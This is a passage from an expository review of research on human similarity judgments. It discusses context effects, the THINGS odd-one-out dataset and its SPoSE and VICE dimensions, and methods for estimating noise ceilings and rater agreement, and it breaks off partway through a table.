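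Pooling is also a problem for the Austria result. Under the standard rule, if similarities are fixed and everyone shares them, the ratio of Sweden's votes to Hungary's can't depend on the third candidate. The ratio was 49 to 36 with Poland and 14 to 60 with Norway, which looks like clear evidence that the similarities changed. Medin, Goldstone and Markman (1995) offered another explanation, borrowed from research on consumer choice. A new flavor of ice cream takes most of its customers from the flavor it most resembles, and Norway may likewise have taken votes from Sweden.

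If half of all people find Austria most like the Nordic countries and the other half find it most like Hungary and Poland, a choice between Sweden, Hungary and Poland gives Sweden 50 percent and the other two 25 percent each. Replacing Poland with Norway gives Sweden and Norway 25 percent each and Hungary 50, so Sweden's share halves although nobody has changed their mind. In the real data, Sweden got 49 percent in the group shown Poland, and Sweden and Norway together got 40 percent in the group shown Norway. If every vote for Norway would otherwise have gone to Sweden, and every vote for Poland to Hungary, the shift shrinks from 35 points to 9, or about three students.

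Rankings give a better test. The share of people who rank Sweden above Hungary should fall if Norway changes which features people compare, but stay the same if Norway only draws choices away from Sweden. In *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, Evers and Lakens (2014) ran preregistered replications of the country experiment and an earlier one with drawn faces, in which people picked the face most similar to a neutral one. In each of four samples, about 200 to 250 people first chose the most similar item and then ranked all three.

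| Items | Participants | Average shift in first choices | Shift in rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Dutch students | −2.8 points | −2.9 points |
| Faces | US online workers | 18.3 points | 17.5 points |
| Countries | Dutch students | 7.8 points | −1.2 points |
| Countries | US online workers | 4.4 points | 1.2 points |

A positive number is a shift in the direction Tversky predicted. For countries, the effect on first choices was small and the effect on rankings was close to zero, so votes moving between similar candidates probably explain most of the shift. The faces are harder to interpret because the two samples disagree. Tversky's own result for faces was also too large to explain by votes moving between similar candidates, since a single frowning face got 44 percent of the votes, while two frowning faces together got 20 percent. Evers and Lakens suggest that context may change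 similarity only when people can see the relevant features directly, as they can with the shape of a mouth.

Another of Tversky and Gati's studies avoids the problem because participants rated pairs instead of choosing among candidates. On a scale from 1 to 20, they rated pairs of neighboring countries from the same continent 0.57 points more similar when the list mixed European and American pairs than when all the pairs came from one continent. This is some evidence that context can change similarity itself, but the change is small, and it came from the whole list of pairs. Tversky and Gati described their effects as "relatively small" and still recommended maps as approximations.

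### The reply from spatial models

A map can allow for changing similarities if its dimensions can stretch and shrink. Nosofsky proposed in 1986 that people keep the same representation of a set of items from one task to another, but attend to its dimensions differently. In a simple version, the distance between items i and j is

d_ij = Σ w_m |x_im − x_jm|,

where x_im is the position of item i on dimension m and w_m is the attention that the dimension receives in the current context. The weights add up to 1. Suppose chrome scores 9 for hardness and 9 for looking metallic, and moonstone scores 8 and 2. If paper leads people to put 0.9 of their attention on hardness, the distance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. If tin leads them to put 0.9 on the metallic look, it is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.4. The positions are the same in both cases.

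In *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, Nosofsky tested the idea on category learning. He built a map of 16 stimuli from the errors people made in telling them apart, then used it to predict how people sorted the same stimuli in four category tasks. The predictions were accurate only if attention to the dimensions changed from task to task.

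This answers the objection about context but not the one about direction, since the weighted distance between chrome and moonstone is still the same in both directions. It also doesn't explain how a third item sets the weights. In a category task, the categories determine which dimensions are useful, but a triplet comes with no such categories. A model with new weights for every triplet could fit almost any answers. In 1985, Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin had concluded more pessimistically that there is "no unique answer" to how similar two objects are, because the weights vary with context and task.

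Schmidt and colleagues average over third items, which avoids the need for a unique answer. The score then describes the pair across the contexts in a particular collection, whichever kind of context effect is at work, but it can't show what happens in any one context.

In their data, a model with fixed similarities predicted 71.9 percent of new answers, and they estimated that no model of the pooled answers could exceed 73.8 percent. These results suggest that letting similarities vary between triplets could add at most about two percentage points of accuracy for randomly chosen materials. The variation could still matter more in triplets designed to produce it, or change how often people give each answer without changing which is most common.

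### Adding context to model comparisons

The usual way of getting a triplet choice from a vision network also assumes fixed similarities, because each image has the same representation in every triplet. In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) let the similarities depend on a fourth image, the context. They used data from an earlier experiment in which people saw a query image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. They turned each trial into six triplets, each with the two chosen images and one of the six rejected ones. They counted the rejected image as the human odd one out and used the query as the context.

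Their model scores the similarity of images i and j in context c as

s_ij|c = x_iᵀ A_c x_j,

where x_i and x_j are the images' representations, after an adjustment that is the same in every context and scaling to length 1. A_c is a table of weights that the model computes from the context image. If A_c gave equal weight to everything, the score would be the ordinary cosine similarity. The model learns from about a million triplets how the context should change the weights, and then uses the standard choice rule.

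In one example, the triplet consists of images of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. Without context, the model pairs the two vehicles and leaves out the dog. With a deer as the context, it pairs the two images that contain animals and leaves out the canoe, as the human participant did.

Born and colleagues tested three networks, each in its original form and in a version trained in earlier work to match human similarity judgments more closely. The table shows the odd-one-out accuracy of the three human-aligned versions on new trials, where guessing would score 33 percent.

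| Network | Unadjusted | Same adjustment in every context | Adjustment depends on context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ViT | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

Across all six versions, they estimated the gain from context at 7.9 to 9.2 percentage points. (The "up to 15%" in their abstract is a relative improvement, such as 8.9 points on top of 59.8.)

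The gain doesn't show that context changed how similar people found the images. Participants picked the images most like the query rather than judging these triplets, and the models without context had no access to the query. A rule that uses fixed similarities and leaves out the image least like the query might also have done much better than those models. The new formula can reproduce this rule. If A_c is the outer product of the query's representation with itself, the score for a pair is the first image's similarity to the query times the second's, so when these similarities are positive, the image least like the query is always the odd one out. Comparing the model with this rule would show how much of the gain comes from changing weights. Born and colleagues acknowledge the related limitation that two images can both resemble the query without resembling each other.

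### What the instructions do

Experimenters can also change which features count by telling people what to look for. Kim, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, recruited 695 students to judge triplets from the same 190 everyday objects. Some picked the two items most similar in appearance, with the suggestion that they think about size, color and shape. Others picked the two most similar in concept, with the suggestion that they think about what the items are for and how people use them. A third set picked the two they would be most likely to find together. For each instruction, one group saw photographs and another saw only the objects' names.

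For parrot, chick and tractor, the odd one out under the third instruction is the parrot, because the chick and the tractor both belong on a farm. When people pair by concept, the two birds go together and the tractor is left out. Across all the objects, similarity scores from photographs closely resembled those from names when the instruction was the same, so the kind of similarity people looked for mattered more than whether they could see the objects. But the students had practiced with worked examples and feedback, which included warnings against the other kinds of similarity. The study therefore shows that people can follow such instructions, but not which kind of similarity they would choose on their own.

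Robinson, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of visual object coding within and across the hemispheres*, used a set that put appearance and meaning in direct conflict. It combined photographs of six kinds of thing, such as birds and boats, with written words for them. People chose either the item that "looks different" or the one that is "conceptually different". Robinson and colleagues compared the resulting dissimilarities with two simple patterns, one that separated words from photographs and one that separated the six kinds of thing:

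| Pattern | Correlation, "looks different" | Correlation, "conceptually different" |
|---|---|---|
| Words apart from photographs | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Six kinds of thing apart | 0.30 | 0.59 |

The instruction changed which pattern dominated, but both groups' judgments showed both patterns, and the two sets of dissimilarities correlated at 0.61. People seem unable or unwilling to ignore meaning completely when asked about appearance.

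Many odd-one-out experiments give no criterion, so each person decides what kind of similarity to use and may decide differently on the next triplet. When two people disagree about the parrot, they may agree on every fact about the three items but be using different kinds of similarity. A narrower instruction, such as one that names a single visual aspect of an image, reduces this ambiguity, but the judgments then measure only that kind of similarity.

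### "Most similar" and "most different"

In the contrast model, asking for the most similar pair in a triplet need not be equivalent to asking for the most different item, even though choosing a pair also leaves one item over. People may give more weight to shared features when they judge similarity and to distinctive features when they judge difference. A pair with many features of both kinds could then be both more similar and more different than another pair. Suppose one pair has shared features worth 10 and distinctive features worth 8, and another has 4 and 3. If similarity is twice the shared features minus the distinctive ones, the first pair scores 12 and the second 5. If difference is the distinctive features minus half the shared ones, the first pair scores 3 and the second 1.

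Tversky and Gati found such cases by asking 30 students which of two pairs of countries was more similar and another 30 which was more different. In the first group, 67 percent chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal, and in the second, 70 percent did. If the two questions were exact opposites, the percentages for a pair should add up to 100. Over 20 sets, the sum for the better-known pair averaged 113.5. But the effect depends on the choice of items. When students rated 21 ordinary pairs of countries for similarity and for difference, the two sets of ratings were almost perfect opposites, with a correlation of −0.98.

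*Cognitive complexity explains processing asymmetry in judgments of similarity versus difference* (Ichien, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found a larger gap when surface features conflicted with relations. In the study, 184 students saw a reference and two options. Some were asked which option was more similar to the reference, and others which was more different. With bee and hive as the reference, one option was plane and airport, which has the same relation because a plane belongs in an airport as a bee does in a hive. The other was butterfly and wing, which is closer in topic to bee and hive but has a different relation. On such trials, students chose the option with the matching relation 61 percent of the time when asked which was more similar, and 62 percent of the time when asked which was more different.

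Ichien and colleagues explain this by mental effort. Relations are harder to process than features, and judging difference is harder than judging similarity, so people who look for differences tend to rely on features. Trials with a clear answer support this explanation. When the options differed only in their relations, students judging similarity were right 81 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for those judging difference. When the options differed only in features, both groups were right 84 percent of the time.

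The wording of an odd-one-out question may therefore affect its answers. Robinson and colleagues asked for the item that differs, while Kim and colleagues asked for the two most similar. If the findings of Ichien and colleagues carry over, asking for the item that differs should favor surface features, and asking for the two most similar should give more weight to relations. The trials in Ichien and colleagues' study had a reference item, so they don't show how large the effect would be without one. The wording is likely to matter more for scenes and stories, whose parts are related to one another, than for photographs of single objects.

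Models usually answer by finding the most similar pair, which corresponds to asking people which two items are most similar. If people are instead asked which item is different, a model that captures relations well could seem to disagree with them merely because of the wording. Researchers could test this by giving the same triplets to two groups, one with each wording. If the groups' answers differed systematically, no single set of similarities could predict both.

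## The THINGS dataset and the dimensions found in 4.7 million judgments

THINGS is a collection of 26,107 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Online participants made 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments of these objects without being told what kind of similarity to use. Two methods, SPoSE and VICE, convert the judgments into a few dozen dimensions, most of which have obvious names such as "red" or "animal-related." Riesenhuber (2020), in *How the mind sees the world*, concluded from an early version that people share a mental representation of objects with a small number of meaningful dimensions. The dimensions predict people's choices well, but their number and exact content also depend on the amount of data and the method.

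### Collecting the judgments

The 1,854 objects are a broad sample of the concrete things with names in American English, including faces, body parts and substances such as sand. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* describes how Martin Hebart and colleagues collected the judgments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Workers saw three photographs side by side, without captions, and clicked on the odd one out. The researchers told them to focus on the object in each picture but did not tell them what makes an object the odd one out. Each object was always shown in the same photograph.

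Workers earned $0.10 for each set of 20 trials and could do as many sets as they liked. The median answer took 2.8 seconds, so a set lasted little more than a minute. In total, the researchers paid workers about $27,600 for 5.5 million answers. Because this kind of pay rewards speed, they screened for carelessness by excluding workers who repeatedly answered too fast, whose answers were too repetitive, or who gave more than three different ages. This removed 14.8 percent of the answers and left 4,699,160 from 12,340 people.

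Hebart and colleagues chose the triplets at random but balanced them so that each pair of objects appeared in about eight trials. Only 1.5 percent of pairs appeared in fewer than six. The average participant gave about 380 answers, far too few to map how one person judges 1,854 objects, so any analysis of the whole collection has to pool answers from many people. The researchers also repeated a few thousand triplets many times to measure how much people agree with one another and with themselves.

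### How SPoSE works

Psychologists previously studied the features of objects by asking people to list them, or to rate objects on scales that experts had chosen. Zheng and colleagues point out that someone listing the properties of a tomato is unlikely to mention that an unhappy audience might throw it. They developed SPoSE (sparse positive similarity embedding) to infer features from odd-one-out answers instead.

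SPoSE gives each object a list of coordinates, one for each dimension, and none of them can be negative. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their lists. Suppose there were only three dimensions, with these invented coordinates:

| Object | Food | Red | Throwable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Milk | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lipstick | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Rock | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |

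The tomato's similarity to milk is 1.5 × 1.4 = 2.1, which comes entirely from food. Its similarity to lipstick is 1.8, from redness, and its similarity to a rock is 0.8, because people can throw both. All other pairs have a similarity of zero. For the triplet of tomato, lipstick and rock, the exponential choice rule gives a probability of 0.65 that people keep the tomato with the lipstick, 0.24 that they keep it with the rock, and 0.11 that they keep the lipstick with the rock.

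In practice the algorithm has to find the coordinates, and the dimensions have no names at first. It starts with 90 dimensions of random numbers and adjusts them to minimize

−Σ_t log P_t + λ Σ_i Σ_f x_if, with every x_if ≥ 0.

P_t is the probability that the choice rule gives to the answer a person actually gave to triplet t, and x_if is the coordinate of object i on dimension f. The first term is large when the model assigns low probabilities to people's answers. If a participant pairs the tomato with the lipstick, the answer adds 0.43 to the total, but pairing the lipstick with the rock would add 2.23. The second term penalizes the sum of all coordinates, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The tomato keeps its 0.5 for being throwable only if that coordinate improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Most coordinates don't, so they shrink to zero or close to it. The researchers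 choose the λ that best predicts judgments they held back.

The penalty also merges duplicate dimensions. If an object has the same coordinate a on two identical dimensions, replacing them with a single dimension with coordinate √2·a gives the same similarities but reduces the object's penalty from 2a to about 1.4a. A penalty on squared coordinates would not have this effect, because it would be 2a² in both cases. Zheng and colleagues fitted the model to 1.45 million judgments and discarded 41 of the 90 dimensions because they had shrunk so far. The typical object had nonzero coordinates on 14 of the remaining 49.

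Together, the two constraints make the dimensions interpretable. Without them, the food and red axes in the example could rotate by 45 degrees without changing any similarity. The tomato would move from (1.5, 1.2) to (1.91, −0.21) and milk from (1.4, 0) to (0.99, −0.99), and their dot product would still be 2.1. But each new axis would mix food with redness, and neither would have an obvious name. SPoSE rules out this rotation because it produces negative coordinates. Requiring nonnegative coordinates also prevents dimensions from canceling each other, so every similarity is a sum of things that two objects have in common.

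A researcher names a dimension by looking at the objects with the highest coordinates on it. If tomato, lipstick and fire truck come first, the dimension is probably redness. Once the dimensions are named, the researcher can read from the tomato's coordinates that it is very much a food, quite red, and slightly throwable.

### What VICE changes

SPoSE gives each coordinate a single value, with no estimate of its uncertainty. It also needs an arbitrary cutoff for discarding dimensions. For the full dataset, Hebart and colleagues removed any dimension on which every object scored below 0.1.

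VICE replaces each value with a normal distribution, whose mean is the best estimate of the coordinate and whose standard deviation measures its uncertainty. Instead of using SPoSE's penalty, VICE assumes that most coordinates are close to zero and a few are large. It models this with a mixture of a narrow and a wide normal distribution, both centered on zero. The algorithm repeatedly draws coordinates from the current distributions, sets negative draws to zero, and checks how well the result predicts people's answers. It then adjusts the distributions to improve the predictions without moving further from the starting assumption than the data justify.

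The standard deviations are a better basis for discarding dimensions. Suppose two coordinates both have a mean of 0.3, but one has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other 0.4. The chance that the true value is zero or less is about 0.1 percent for the first and 23 percent for the second, but SPoSE would treat them alike. VICE keeps a dimension only if enough objects have coordinates reliably above zero, after a correction for the large number of tests.

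Under this rule, the number of dimensions still depends on the researcher, who sets the widths and proportions of the two starting distributions. *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials* applied VICE to judgments of wood samples and compared many such settings. The five best models had between five and nine dimensions, but the similarities from the best model correlated at 0.92 on average with those from the other four. The judgments therefore constrained the similarities between samples much more tightly than the number of dimensions.

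### From 49 dimensions to 66

The same question arises with THINGS, where the first 1.46 million judgments gave 49 dimensions and the full 4.7 million gave 66. Hebart and colleagues had expected an increase. They had fitted SPoSE to growing portions of the first dataset, in steps of 100,000 judgments, and found that the number of dimensions kept rising. They then fitted a curve to the increase,

number of dimensions = a + b·e^(−cx),

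where x is the number of judgments. The curve leveled off at 67.5 dimensions, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 62 to 75, and predicted about 66.5 for a dataset of 4.5 to 5 million. The result of 66 was therefore very close to the prediction. But a curve of this form always levels off, so the fit can't show that the number of dimensions would stop growing with ten times as much data.

SPoSE can also reach different solutions from different random starting values. Zheng and colleagues ran their model 11 more times and got between 47 and 50 dimensions. On average, about 39 dimensions in one run had a correlation of at least 0.8 with a dimension in another, so roughly ten of the 49 were less stable.

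For the full dataset, Hebart and colleagues ran the model from 72 random starts. They compared each dimension in a run with its most similar counterpart in each of the other 71 runs, and averaged the correlations. They published the run with the highest average across its dimensions. This avoids choosing an unusual solution, but doesn't guarantee that each of the 66 dimensions would appear in most runs.

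The additional dimensions did not improve predictions overall. The 49-dimension model predicted 64.60 percent of new choices and the 66-dimension model 64.13 percent, against a noise ceiling of about 68 percent. The first dataset already contained nearly everything needed to predict choices among randomly selected objects. The small drop doesn't mean that the larger model is worse, because the two figures come from different sets of held-out judgments.

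The extra data did help with finer distinctions. Some of the new dimensions separated properties that the old model had mixed together, such as being a plant and being green. Others were narrower, such as dessert instead of food. Random triplets contain little information about such distinctions. If a tenth of the objects were animals, only about one triplet in a thousand would consist of three animals, or about 1,500 triplets in the first dataset and 4,700 in the full one.

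Hebart and colleagues tested the finer distinctions on eight existing sets of similarity judgments within categories such as animals, furniture and vegetables. They calculated the model's similarity scores using only third items from the same category. The larger model's scores correlated more strongly with people's judgments in seven of the eight sets, and the average gain across all eight was 0.041. The gain is modest, but it appeared in judgments that other researchers had collected with different tasks or photographs. The correlation of 0.90 that Zheng and colleagues found for 48 objects doesn't test the model on a new task, because the human similarity scores also came from odd-one-out choices.

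### A different method finds 35

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, analyzed the same 4.7 million judgments without using a choice rule. They first gave each pair the usual score, the share of its triplets in which people kept it together, but added 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator. A pair kept together in three of eight triplets therefore gets 0.4 instead of 0.375. They then fitted non-negative coordinates by minimizing the squared differences between the coordinates' dot products and these scores.

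It chooses the number of dimensions by hiding some of the scores and testing how well models with different numbers of dimensions predict them. The scores constrain one another, so when enough of them are visible, the rest are almost determined, and the test then favors models with too many dimensions. Mahner, Lam and colleagues therefore left only a small share of the scores visible. The test selected 35 dimensions.

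| Method | Judgments | Dimensions | New choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPoSE | 1.46 million | 49 | 64.60% |
| SPoSE | 4.70 million | 66 | 64.13% |
| Similarity-based factorization | 4.70 million | 35 | 63.97% |

The new method scored less than 0.2 points below SPoSE on the same data, with about half as many dimensions. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues used VICE to compare people with a vision network and found 68 dimensions in the human judgments, slightly more than SPoSE found.

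These numbers don't all measure the same thing. SPoSE puts its dot products through an exponential formula, while the factorization method treats its own as direct estimates of how often people keep a pair together. Stretching or squeezing a similarity scale can change how many dimensions a good fit requires. The sparse test may also miss dimensions that matter for only a few objects, the kind that the larger dataset added to SPoSE. Still, predictive accuracy gives no reason to prefer 66 to 35, so 66 is best read as the level of detail that one method found in one dataset.

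Gauthaman and Bonner (2025), in *Shared high-dimensional latent structure in the neural and mental representations of objects*, argue that the true number of dimensions is much higher. They took the 66 coordinates of 720 objects and used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the objects vary most, then the direction with the next most variation, and so on. The variation fell steadily from one direction to the next, following a power law, without dropping to nothing. They also found that many of the 66 dimensions correlate with one another, so they are not separate factors. If the pattern continues past 66, the number of dimensions that researchers find will depend mostly on how small an effect their data can detect. Gauthaman and Bonner expect it to continue, but a model with 66 dimensions can't provide evidence of a sixty-seventh, so new analyses would have to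 test this.

### Whether these are dimensions of the mind

The best evidence that the dimensions reflect how people think about objects comes from other tasks. Riesenhuber describes an experiment in which people rated individual objects along the 49 dimensions, guided only by example images with high and low values. From these ratings, the researchers could predict how similar people would find pairs of the objects. People can therefore recognize and apply the dimensions without being told what they are.

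Zheng and colleagues tested whether the coordinates carry information about more than similarity. They could identify an object's category, out of 23, from its 49 coordinates with 84.6 percent accuracy. The coordinates also correlated at about 0.55 with ratings of how typical each object is of its category. But 300-number representations computed from text and a dictionary database, without any triplet judgments, did equally well at identifying categories and nearly as well at predicting typicality. These text-based representations predicted only 49 percent of the triplet choices, while SPoSE predicted 64 percent. The judgments thus seem to add information mainly about which properties people use to compare objects and how much weight they give them.

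The dimensions' names are weaker evidence. Martin Hebart, one of the researchers, labeled all 66 dimensions by looking at them, and had also labeled the original 49. Other people's labels for the 49 mostly agreed with his, but this shows only that the top objects in a dimension have something obvious in common, not that people used that property when they made their choices. Mahner, Lam and colleagues warn that if a model has too many dimensions, the extra ones can fit noise and may still look meaningful.

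The form of the dimensions also comes partly from the method. SPoSE is built to find non-negative dimensions with many zeros, however the mind represents objects. Zheng and colleagues tried a version that used distances instead of dot products, and it performed only slightly worse. The judgments therefore provide little evidence about whether people add up shared properties, as SPoSE assumes, or compare positions in a space.

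Each object appeared in only one photograph, so if the apple in the photograph is red, the model makes redness a property of apples. To avoid this, Stoinski, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Multidimensional Mental Representations of Object Images and Object Nouns*, collected 1.3 million odd-one-out judgments of 1,388 object nouns, without photographs, and found 50 dimensions. The resulting similarities correlated at 0.83 with those from the 49 image-based dimensions, so most of the structure doesn't depend on the particular pictures. The two sets differed mainly in their visual dimensions. The nouns produced a few related to shape but none for color or texture, so color seems to matter much less when people read an object's name than when they see the object.

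The near match between the 50 dimensions and the 49 from photographs may partly reflect the similar sizes of the two datasets, since the number from photographs rose to 66 when the dataset tripled. The agreement between the similarities is stronger evidence that words and pictures draw on the same knowledge.

In *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*, Contier, Baker and Hebart (2024) wanted to predict how people's brains respond to individual photographs, such as those of red and green apples, so they needed coordinates for each photograph. They used CLIP-ViT, a neural network trained on images paired with text, to predict all 66 coordinates for every photograph in THINGS. A green apple can therefore score lower on redness than a red one without any new judgments. However, the coordinates of the new photographs are a network's estimates,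 so they can't serve as independent human data for testing similar networks. They are also likely to be less reliable for small differences, such as those between two breeds of dog, because the original judgments contain few such comparisons.

None of these results show that any one person uses all 66 dimensions. If some people attend mostly to color and others mostly to function, a model of their pooled answers will still contain both kinds of dimension. People repeat their own answers more often than they match other people's, so at least some of the disagreement reflects lasting differences between individuals. Testing Riesenhuber's conclusion that people share one representation would require enough answers from each person to fit their dimensions separately.

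## How far raters agree with each other and with themselves

When many people judge the same THINGS triplet, the most common answer accounts for about 68 percent of their answers on average. A person who judges the same triplet twice gives the same answer about 86 percent of the time. The 68 percent figure limits how well any single set of similarities can predict people's choices. The gap suggests that people differ in lasting ways, but its size depends on how researchers computed both numbers and on how much people remembered of their first answers.

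### Majority answers and agreement between two people

*THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* describes four sets of repeated trials. For three of the sets, Hebart and colleagues showed 1,000 random triplets to many different workers, planning for 25 or 40 answers per triplet. They computed the share of answers that went to the most common choice for each triplet, then averaged the shares. The average was 68.91 percent for the set collected with the first 1.46 million judgments, and 68.74 and 67.67 percent for the two later sets.

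A ceiling of 68 percent doesn't mean that two people agree 68 percent of the time. Take the triplet of suit, flamingo and car, with probabilities of 0.665 for the flamingo, 0.245 for the car and 0.090 for the suit. Anyone who always predicts the flamingo will be right 66.5 percent of the time. But two randomly chosen people agree only if both pick the flamingo, both pick the car or both pick the suit, which has a probability of

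0.665² + 0.245² + 0.090² = 0.51.

The two measures are easy to confuse. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, write that different people agree on a THINGS triplet about two thirds of the time, but that figure describes matches with the most common answer. Agreement between two people can't be higher than this, and is probably lower. How much lower depends on how the disagreement is spread over the triplets, as three invented collections with the same ceiling show:

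| How people answer | Match with the most common answer | Agreement between two people |
|---|---|---|
| Every triplet splits 4 to 1 to 1 | 67% | 50% |
| Every triplet splits 2 to 1 to 0 | 67% | 56% |
| Half the triplets are unanimous, half split evenly three ways | 67% | 67% |

A model that always gives the most common answer can match people's answers more often than people match one another's, so a vision model that scores above human agreement may only be predicting the most common answer.

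### Computing a noise ceiling

Hebart and colleagues note that their method slightly overestimates the ceiling because it always counts the most common answer in the sample. If 30 people choose among the three items at random, each item should get 10 votes, but one usually gets more by luck, and the largest count averages about 12.7. The method would give a ceiling of about 42 percent, although nobody could predict these answers more than 33 percent of the time.

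Avitan and Golan avoid this by leaving out one person at a time. They remove one answer, find the most common answer among the remaining people, and check whether the removed answer matches it. They repeat this for every person and average the results. For one triplet, the score is

a = (c₁m₁ + c₂m₂ + c₃m₃) / T,

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the numbers of people who chose each item and T is their total. The value m₁ is 1 if item 1 is still the sole winner after losing one vote, ½ or ⅓ if it ties for first place, and 0 otherwise, and likewise for the other items.

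If 30 people split 17, 8 and 5, both methods give 17/30, or 57 percent. If they split 11, 10 and 9, the simple method gives 37 percent. In the second method, leaving out one of the 11 creates a 10–10 tie, which counts as half a match. Everyone else's answer misses, so the triplet scores 5.5/30, or 18 percent, which is below the guessing rate. Over many triplets, however, random clickers would average the correct 33 percent, because the removed answer doesn't affect the vote. Unlike the simple method, the second method tends to give a slightly low figure, because a small group sometimes votes for an item that most people wouldn't choose.

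Researchers can report agreement between raters as a range. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) predicts each participant's judgments from the group average, which includes that participant's own answers for the upper bound and excludes them for the lower bound.

The choice of method matters most when each triplet has few raters. For *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials*, four people judged each of 1,218 anchored triplets of rotating wood samples. All four gave the same answer to 569 triplets (47 percent), three agreed on 439 (36 percent), and the remaining 210 (17 percent) ended in a tie. These counts give three different measures of agreement, shown here next to what four people flipping coins would produce:

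| Measure | Wood samples | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common answer | 82% | 69% |
| Match with the majority of the other three people | 74% | 50% |
| Agreement between two people | 70% | 50% |

The researchers compared their approximate ceiling of 82 percent with a guessing rate of 50 percent, but the measure they used for the ceiling would reach 69 percent even if everyone guessed. They also described people as consistent on the 83 percent of triplets where at least three agreed, but random guessing would produce that much agreement on 62.5 percent of triplets. The true ceiling probably lies between 74 and 82 percent, so their best model, which predicted 76.9 percent of the test answers, may already be close to it.

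With 25 or more raters per triplet, the methods differ much less. Avitan and Golan got 67.8 percent by leaving one person out, using 1,000 THINGS triplets that were each judged by about 30 people. Published ceilings for THINGS range from about two thirds to 68.91 percent because researchers used different triplets, numbers of raters and formulas. Hebart and colleagues' estimates also have margins of error of about ±1.1 percentage points, so chance could explain most of the spread.

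Comparing a model's accuracy with the ceiling gives a fairer measure of its performance. SPoSE, with 66 dimensions, predicted 64.13 percent of choices, which is 30.8 points above guessing. A ceiling of 68.74 percent is 35.4 points above guessing, and a ceiling of 67.67 percent is 34.3 points above, so the model captured between 87 and 90 percent of the possible improvement. A model that predicts the same answer for everyone can improve little on this, but one that took account of who was answering might do much better.

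### One person, two answers

Repeating trials with the same people can show whether a split of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 among the three choices comes from people who waver or from people with fixed but different answers. People would repeat their own answer 51 percent of the time if they each chose with those probabilities, and every time if their answers were fixed.

For their fourth set of trials, Hebart and colleagues tested whether workers agreed with themselves by showing them the same triplet twice within a task of 20 trials. Consistency was 86.34 percent. They used the same 1,000 triplets as in one of the sets that measured agreement between different people, so easier triplets can't explain the difference between the two results.

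Hebart and colleagues don't specify how they scored the repeats, so it's unclear how much more often people matched themselves than matched others. If 86.34 percent is how often people repeated their answer, it should be compared with agreement between two people, which is somewhere between 51 and 69 percent. But if the researchers scored two answers the way they scored 40, by the share of the most common one, a changed answer would count as 50 percent consistent, and people would have repeated their answers only 73 percent of the time. People matched themselves more often than they matched others under both scoring methods, but the difference could be as small as 4 points or as large as 35.

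Memory could explain some of this consistency. The second showing came at least 16 trials after the first, or roughly a minute later at about three seconds per trial. A worker who recognized the three pictures might repeat the earlier answer to be consistent or to save effort. Hebart and colleagues therefore call the figure an upper bound. Even without remembering the pictures, someone who was comparing colors the first time may still be doing so a minute later, but not the next day. Repeating the triplets after a week would show how much of the consistency lasts.

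Another way to rule out memory is to use a person's answers to predict their choices on different triplets. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, did this with 504 people's odd-one-out judgments of faces. A model that ignored individual differences predicted 58.8 percent of the answers correctly. After it was adjusted to 20 answers from each person, it predicted 65.0 percent of that person's other answers. On faces that had appeared neither in its training nor among the 20 answers, it improved from 57.4 to 62.9 percent. Remembering an earlier answer can't produce such a gain, and neither can careless clicking, because random answers contain no information about later ones. The gain was at most one percentage point in another collection of face triplets where people already agreed closely.

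The same seems to hold for everyday objects. In *Modeling, Measuring, and Mapping Individual Differences in Mental Object Representations*, researchers gave an odd-one-out task to 779 people in the United States and found that allowing for individual differences improved their predictions of people's choices. In 199 people, they could measure these differences reliably and relate them to age and gender. A passing frame of mind would not easily explain a link with age or gender.

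If 86.34 percent were the highest accuracy possible for predictions tailored to each person, SPoSE's 64.13 percent would capture only 58 percent of the possible improvement over guessing. The doubts about memory and scoring make the real share uncertain, but how well a model appears to perform depends heavily on whether researchers count differences between people as noise.

### Why people disagree

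Some triplets have no clear answer. In *Representation of perceived prosodic similarity of conversational feedback* (2025), participants heard three recordings of the same short response, of the kind listeners make during a conversation, and chose the two that sounded most alike. Three people judged each triplet, and there were 1,200 triplets from each of two speech collections. They were unanimous on 486 triplets from one collection and 394 from the other, compared with 133 per collection expected from random clicking. The researchers explain that the recordings in some triplets all sounded very different, while those in others were practically indistinguishable.

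Keeping only the triplets on which all three raters agree gives a cleaner test, but it makes a model's accuracy look higher than it would on a random sample. It also removes triplets on which people have firm but different opinions, and three answers aren't enough to distinguish those from triplets where everyone is guessing.

People also attend to different things. *Finding motifs in mental representations of faces, places, and objects* (Colón and Rogers, 2025) criticizes the "assumption of universality," which treats everyone's mental representation as the same apart from random variation. Colón and Rogers generated pictures of faces, places and objects that varied in five attributes, and recruited about 40 people for each kind of picture. Each person answered 600 anchored triplet questions, using any criteria they liked. Colón and Rogers computed a separate map for each person and grouped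 people whose maps had similar shapes.

The raters who judged faces fell into three groups. To find out what each group attended to, the researchers tested how well they could identify each attribute of a face from the face's position on that group's map. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Attribute of the picture | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
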